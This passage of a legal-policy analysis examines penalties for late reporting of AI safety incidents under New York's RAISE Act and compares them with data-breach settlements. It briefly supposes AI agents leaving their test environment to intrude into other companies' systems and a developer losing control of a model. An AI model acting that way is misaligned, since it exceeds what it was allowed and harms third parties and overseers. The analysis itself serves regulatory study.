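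The state would find it hard to defend the earlier date using the announcement alone, because the announcement did not identify OpenAI's models. It would need more evidence, such as a message showing that an OpenAI engineer had read the news and recognised the company's own test.

#### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

The complaint cites two laws in its caption. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53, and the opening allegations are about inadequate safeguards, misleading assurances and an obstructed investigation rather than a missed deadline.

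Bonta does not explain this choice in the complaint's introduction. The most likely reason is that he could hardly base his case on a missing report when California officials had already said, as Pho reports, that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a business practice that violates another statute, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to follow them might also violate SB 53, whether or not the incident met the reporting threshold.

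Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But the violations in a deception case are the misleading statements, and the penalty could be far larger if the court counted every customer who received one.

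### A New York case below the threshold

If the same attack happened in 2027 and New York agreed with California about the threshold, James would be in Bonta's position. She could not sue over a missed deadline, because no deadline would have applied. Her case would have to rely mostly on the company's public statements.

She would have some grounds for suing that the caption of Bonta's complaint does not cite. The RAISE Act bans misleading statements and departures from a published framework, whether or not a critical safety incident occurs. The state could therefore sue a large developer for breaking a promise to monitor a test, even if nothing went wrong during the test.

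New York's general consumer law would reach further, because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. James used it against Dunkin', alongside section 899-aa. The state does not have to prove intent to deceive, and since early 2026 the law has also covered unfair and abusive practices, which brings it closer to California's. But the law is about dealings with consumers, so a developer could argue that a technical paper about its test environment was written for researchers and played no part in anyone's decision to buy a subscription.

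The hacking laws in the September alert look less promising. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly penalises people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside their test environment. The state would have to argue that a company that runs an agent it knows to be dangerous is as responsible for the agent's intrusions as for its own. Courts have not settled that question.

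To prove deception, the state would need different evidence from the records that show when the reporting deadline started to run. It would compare each public assurance with what staff knew on the day the company made it. For instance, whether the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in July contradict an assurance of constant oversight depends on the exact words, when the company used them, and what other monitoring it had in place.

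Such a case is also slow. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may be quick for a lawsuit. But a lawsuit can't replace a report that reaches DIGIT in time for officials to warn the next company whose systems the agents might enter.

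## How large the penalty could be

New York bases the penalty for a missed breach notice mainly on how many people the business failed to warn. The penalty for a missed AI incident report will depend on the "severity of the violation", which the RAISE Act does not define. Both laws cap the penalty, and the cap for a first late AI report is $1 million, which may be too little to deter the largest developers.

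### The breach law's formula

The New York State Senate's *Section 899-AA Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) lets a court order a business to make two kinds of payment. One is damages for losses to people who were entitled to a notice and did not get one. For example, if a thief uses a stolen Social Security number to take out a loan four months after the business discovered the breach, the court can make the business pay what the loan cost the victim, because she might have frozen her credit if she had known.

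The other is a civil penalty for knowing or reckless violations. It is the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 per failed notice, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. Before the 2019 amendment, the limit was $10 per failed notice and the cap was $150,000, according to Justia's copy of the old text.

| New Yorkers the business failed to notify | Maximum penalty now | Maximum before the 2019 amendment |
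| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 12,500 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 15,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 4.2 million | $250,000 | $150,000 |

A business reaches the current cap once it has failed to warn 12,500 people, and it pays nothing extra for anyone beyond that. The last row uses the number of New Yorkers affected by the theft at Perry Johnson & Associates, a medical transcription company. For a breach that large, the maximum penalty is about six cents a person.

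The formula does not clearly cover late notices. A business that sent every letter a year late could argue that no notification had "failed", since everyone eventually got one. CoPilot paid even though its patients did get their letters, but it settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

### How settlements exceed the cap

The remedies in section 899-aa are "in addition to any other lawful remedy available", so the Attorney General can bring claims under several laws over one breach and settle them together.

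Violating the ban on deceptive business practices and false advertising can add the most to the penalty. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 350-D Civil penalty* (2023), each violation can cost up to $5,000. If a company promises in its privacy policy to protect customers' data and then doesn't, the state can argue that it deceived its customers. The number of violations is less clear, because a court could count the policy as one violation or count one for each customer who dealt with the company under it.

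Section 63(12) of the Executive Law is broader. It lets the Attorney General sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and ask the judge to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages. The provision sets no penalty per violation, but she can use it to enforce almost any law that a business keeps breaking.

New York's share of the Uber settlement was about $5.1 million, according to The Points Guy, a travel website. The notice law then capped penalties at $150,000, about 3% of that share. Penalties of $5,000 for each of 990 deceptive acts would account for the remaining $4.95 million, and 990 is not many for a company with customers all over the state. But nobody has published a count of such acts, and a company can agree to pay more than a court would have ordered.

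Hilton's payment of $400,000 to New York also exceeded the cap. Kelley Drye explains that the Attorney General relied on the Executive Law and the ban on deceptive practices as well as the notice law. Hilton had told customers on its website that their information was safe, but an investigator found that its security did not meet the card industry's standards.

Some states can seek far larger penalties than New York for a similar failure. Before the joint settlement, Pennsylvania sued Uber for failing to notify at least 13,500 drivers of a data breach and could seek up to $13.5 million, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Shapiro Files Lawsuit against Uber for Massive Data Breach*. New York's formula at the time allowed $135,000 for the same number of failed notices.

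### Five settlements compared

None of the five companies below was subject to a 30-day limit when it gave notice, so the table counts days from discovery. The fifth column shows the largest penalty a court could have imposed under section 899-aa's formula alone.

| Company | Days from discovery to notice | New Yorkers affected | Paid to New York | Maximum under the formula | Other violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
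| CoPilot | 392 | 25,561 | $130,000 | $150,000 | None |
| Hilton | 287 and 137 (two breaches) | Not known | $400,000 | $150,000, or $300,000 if each breach had its own cap | Poor security, deceptive promises about privacy |
| Uber (2016 breach) | 371 | Not known | About $5.1 million | $150,000 | Concealment, poor security |
| National Amusements | 372 | Over 23,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Poor security |
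| Wojeski | At least 462 and 154 (two breaches) | Over 4,700 | $60,000 | About $94,000 | Poor security, including unencrypted data |

The number of affected New Yorkers for National Amusements comes from Legal Newsline's *National Amusements fined $250k for data breach affecting NY employees* (2024), and the number for Wojeski comes from Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY AG Reaches Settlement with Accounting Firm Over Data Breaches*. There is no reliable New York count for Hilton. The 363,952 card numbers in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Hilton Settles Data Breach Investigations with NY and VT AGs* (2017) are the total for the second breach, not just for New York.

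National Amusements' 372-day delay runs from the day it noticed the intrusion to 22 December 2023, when it began sending notices. The company's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives 23 August 2023 as the date of discovery, which would make the delay 121 days. New York's Attorney General evidently did not accept that date.

CoPilot is the only company in the table that paid for late notice alone, and it paid 87% of the maximum under the formula. National Amusements paid exactly the maximum. The office may have used the maximum as a reference point, but the match could also be a coincidence, since that settlement also covered poor security. Only Hilton and Uber paid more than the formula allowed, and both had misled people about more than the date of a breach.

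Two smaller settlements were also well below the $150,000 cap of the time. Trump Hotels paid $50,000 after taking about four months to post a notice about malware, according to Fortune (2016). Bombas, an online sock retailer, paid $65,000 over alleged violations of the notice law, according to Kelley Drye's *Sock Retailer Bombas Agrees to Pay $65,000 to NY over Data Breach* (2019).

### Does a longer delay cost more?

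The length of the delay does not predict the sums in the table. Wojeski waited the longest and paid the least. Uber paid about twenty times as much as National Amusements after nearly the same delay.

Across the five companies, the rank correlation between longest delay and payment to New York is −0.9, where −1 would mean that a longer delay always went with a smaller payment. This is weak evidence that waiting saves money. With five cases, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Adding Uber's first settlement ($20,000 after 162 days) weakens the correlation to about −0.1, or almost no relationship.

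Five cases are too few to show how delay affected the penalty, because they differed in too many other ways. The companies ranged from an Albany accounting firm to a global hotel chain. Some had misled customers, some had poor security, and the law changed in 2019. There are at least as many possible explanations for the sums as there are cases. Every company also waited more than nine months to give notice of at least one breach, so the table doesn't show what the penalty for a ten-day delay would be.

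A better test is to compare what the same company paid different states for the same delay. CoPilot paid New York about $5 per affected resident. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office obtained $120,000 from CoPilot for nearly 1,900 residents, or at least $63 each.

Uber's payments varied even more between states. California received more than $26 million for 174,000 drivers, according to Inverse's *Uber's $148M Settlement*, or about $149 each. New Hampshire received $672,822.71 for 763 drivers, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *New Hampshire Joins $148 million Settlement with Uber Over Data Breach* (2018), or about $882 each. The Washington State Attorney General's Office said the state got a larger share because it had already sued Uber. The delay was the same everywhere, so the differences must come from state laws, bargaining and how the states agreed to divide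 the money.

A company would still be rash to assume that extra delay costs nothing. The Attorney General mentions the length of the delay in nearly every announcement, and a long delay makes a knowing or reckless violation easier to prove. But the settlements don't provide a daily penalty rate that a lawyer could apply to an AI developer.

### What section 1427 allows

The RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty for each violation rather than basing the penalty on the number of people. Under the New York State Senate's text of section 1427, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

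The maximum penalty for a first late report is therefore four times the breach law's cap, and the state does not have to prove that the violation was knowing or reckless. Uber is the only company in the table that paid New York more than $1 million.

Section 1427 does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a large developer fails to report five critical safety incidents during 2027, the Attorney General discovers all of them in 2028, and she brings one lawsuit.

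| How the court counts | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each incident is a violation, and every one after the first is "subsequent" | $1 million + (4 × $3 million) | $13 million |
| A violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier finding against the developer | 5 × $1 million | $5 million |
| The five missing reports are one violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million |

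The $1 million reading is the weakest. The section penalises a developer that "fails to report an incident", in the singular, which suggests one violation for each incident. The Act requires a separate report of each incident, so a developer could not turn the five missed reports into one violation by showing that they had the same cause, such as an employee who left and was never replaced. It would have to show that the five events were parts of one incident, which would be hard if it had filed them internally as five.

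The choice between $13 million and $5 million is closer. In ordinary English, a subsequent violation is a later one, and lawmakers did not mention an earlier judgment. The developer's best argument is that laws often set a higher maximum for repeat offenders because they have ignored a warning, and a developer that had never been sued had received none. The $13 million reading fits the words better, but a cautious lawyer for the state would not count on it.

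The $5 million reading would also make the $3 million maximum hard to use. Companies usually settle these cases without admitting anything, as Uber did in 2016. If a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has found an earlier one, each new violation by a developer that always settles might count as its first. The Attorney General could prevent this by requiring the developer to agree in its first settlement that the case will count as an earlier violation.

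Lawmakers have defined what counts as one violation elsewhere in the General Business Law. The New York State Senate's *Section 199-P Penalties* (2025) makes each noncompliant sale of a zero-emission school bus "a single violation". A similar sentence in section 1427 would remove most of the uncertainty about the five incidents.

One incident can also involve several violations. A developer might fail to report it, break a promise in its published framework to tell the state promptly, and make a misleading statement about the danger. If each counts separately and the second and third are "subsequent", the maximum is $7 million. The section also does not require a later violation to be of the same kind as the first, so a developer that had already paid a penalty for a missing transparency document could face the $3 million maximum the first time it reported an incident late.

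### Smaller developers and longer delays

Section 1427 penalises only large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $501 million therefore risks a $1 million penalty for a missing report, while one with $499 million risks no penalty under the section, even if their models are equally dangerous. Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had many customers.

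A court could have addressed the reasonable concern that a penalty might ruin a small company by setting an amount below the $1 million maximum. Exempting small companies completely leaves the state to rely on them to comply voluntarily, or on section 63(12) if one of them breaks the law repeatedly.

The second gap is that the penalty does not grow with each day of delay, so the maximum is the same whether a report is an hour or a year late. Once the deadline has passed, the vague severity standard is the only part of the penalty rules that gives a developer a reason to file today rather than next month.

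By contrast, the Act does have a daily penalty for paperwork. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), DIGIT can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The office can impose this penalty itself after notice and a hearing, without a lawsuit by the Attorney General. The amount is small, reaching $1 million only after 1,000 days, but it gives a late developer a reason to file sooner.

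The Attorney General could argue that each day without an incident report is a new violation. A report ten days late could then cost up to $28 million ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other nine). A court would probably reject this argument, because section 1427 doesn't say that violations accumulate daily, and New York's lawmakers say so when they want that. In FindLaw's *GBS § 882*, for instance, each day that a violation continues "shall constitute a separate violation".

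### What makes a violation severe

Severity is the only basis for distinguishing a slightly late report from a deliberate cover-up, and lawmakers did not define it. It could mean the harm the incident caused or how badly the developer failed in its duty to report. The second would depend on how late the report was, whether the delay was deliberate, and what officials could have prevented with a timely report.

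The wording favours the second meaning. Section 1422, in the New York State Senate's text, lets DIGIT consider "the severity of any such incident" when it decides whether to forward a report. Section 1427 instead refers to "the severity of the violation", which suggests that lawmakers did not mean the severity of the incident there. On this reading, a developer that spends a year hiding an incident in which someone broke an arm commits a more severe violation than one that reports a death four hours late.

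A court would probably still consider how dangerous the incident was, because officials lose more when a company is silent about a model that could kill people than about one that has already been shut down.

The breach law gives a judge little help in setting the penalty for a missing AI report. In a breach case, the judge can start from the number of people the business failed to notify, but an AI developer owes its report to one office. Under the breach formula, a missing report would count as one failed notice, and the penalty would be the $5,000 minimum.

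A developer could argue that its failure to report on time was not severe because the report would have been confidential anyway, so consumers missed no warning. The Attorney General would then need to show what officials would have done with a timely report.

Suppose the developer of the warehouse agent that broke a worker's arm reports the incident on the tenth day. The delay was serious if another agent injures someone at a different warehouse on the sixth day and DIGIT could have had that warehouse warned by the fourth. If the developer shut down every copy of the agent on the first evening, it would be hard to name anything the delay changed.

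Intent and length of delay are better measures of severity than consequences alone, because the developer controls both. A developer that hides an incident does not know whether the danger is over, and it should not get a smaller penalty because nobody else happened to be hurt. James could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the factors her office will consider.

A Dutch case offers a closer comparison than New York's breach cases. In November 2018 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €600,000, then roughly $680,000, over the same 2016 breach, according to Hunton. Uber had broken a Dutch rule that requires notification within 72 hours. It paid about two-thirds of New York's $1 million maximum for being a year late and hiding the breach. Dutch law does not bind a New York court, but the case suggests that the maximum is not far from another regulator's fine for a very serious failure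 to notify.

### Would $1 million deter a large developer?

For a developer at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about eighteen hours' worth. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $128,000 a minute, would take about eight minutes to earn $1 million and an hour and forty minutes to earn the $13 million maximum for five hidden incidents.

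A penalty deters a company if its expected cost is more than the company expects to gain by breaking the law. A developer usually gains little by not filing a short confidential report, so comparing the penalty with revenue makes it look weaker than it is. Suppose a report would cost $50,000 in legal work, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being caught if it doesn't report. With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of not reporting is $250,000, so reporting is cheaper.

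The calculation changes if the developer fears the consequences of reporting. A report might reveal that staff had ignored the company's own framework, or lead the Attorney General to investigate a new product just before its launch. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in about $185 million a day. If a report put even 1% of one day's revenue at risk, about $1.85 million, the developer would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught and to pay the full $1 million penalty.

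The maximum penalty is therefore probably high enough to persuade a large developer to set up a reliable reporting process, but it is too low on its own to persuade one to report an incident that threatens an important product. Those incidents are rarer, but they are the ones the state most needs to hear about.

#### Reputation

One reply is that the size of the penalty hardly matters, because no developer wants to be the first that New York sues for hiding an AI incident. Customers and investors would notice, particularly if the company had presented itself as careful. Kelley Drye made a similar point about Hilton, which faced damage to its reputation and years of oversight as well as the penalty.

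This is a good argument for reporting on time, since a confidential report does little harm to a company's reputation. It is less convincing once a developer has missed the deadline. If the developer thinks the state is unlikely to find out, fear for its reputation is a reason to keep quiet, as it was for Uber in 2016.

Victims of a data breach can also sue, which adds to the cost. National Amusements faced class actions for negligence, breach of implied contract and invasion of privacy, among other claims, according to Regulatory Oversight. A late AI report is unlikely to lead to similar suits, because the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue and the public would not know the report was late. Someone injured by a model could still sue over the injury under ordinary law.

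#### Court orders

A court order can burden a company more than a penalty does. In the Uber case, each state obtained its own court judgment, and *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2018) describes orders on security and prompt disclosure of future incidents. Similar terms for an AI developer might include regular outside checks of its monitoring, which would be far more intrusive than paying $1 million.

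Section 1427 provides only for a civil penalty. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 Violations* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the Act also allowed injunctions and declarations. The rewrite removed them, so the Attorney General would have to get an order some other way, most likely through section 63(12).

A developer could object that lawmakers meant section 1427 to be the only remedy because, unlike section 899-aa, it does not preserve other remedies. Another article of the General Business Law expressly treats repeated violations as "persistent fraud or illegality" under section 63(12), and Article 44-B has no equivalent. The state could answer that section 63(12) is written in general terms and applies even when a new law doesn't mention it. That is probably right for a developer that repeatedly fails to report, but section 63(12) would be harder to use over a single missed deadline.

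The other route is a settlement, in which a company can agree to terms that a court could not impose. But a developer that risks at most $1 million at trial has little reason to accept ten years of outside assessments to avoid the trial.

#### Other statutes

The ban on deceptive practices could produce much larger penalties. At $5,000 each, 200 violations would total $1 million, and popular AI products have far more than 200 users in New York. If a developer hid an incident in which it lost control of a model, then told its customers that this had never happened, the penalty for that statement could easily exceed the penalty for the missing report.

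But this would penalise the company for what it told its customers, not for failing to report to DIGIT. The state would have much less basis for a claim against a developer that hid the incident and said nothing in public about losing control of its models. Other statutes therefore do little about a quiet failure to report.

#### Higher caps or a daily penalty

The bill the Legislature first passed would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Counsel Stack still shows those figures, although the 2026 rewrite replaced them. With the old caps, the maximum penalty for the five hidden incidents would have been $130 million, $50 million or $10 million under the three readings. A first violation could have taken 2% of annual revenue from a company at the threshold, enough for its board to notice, but a developer that took in $17 billion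 a quarter would have earned the $10 million in about 78 minutes.

Raising the caps would therefore help most with the smaller of the large developers. For the biggest ones, lawmakers would have to tie the maximum to revenue, and even then a developer that had missed the deadline would gain little by reporting sooner. A daily penalty would give it a reason to do so. New York could copy the structure of section 1428 but set a higher rate. At $100,000 a day, a developer would owe $1 million after ten days and $36.5 million after a year. The total would stop growing once the developer filed the report.
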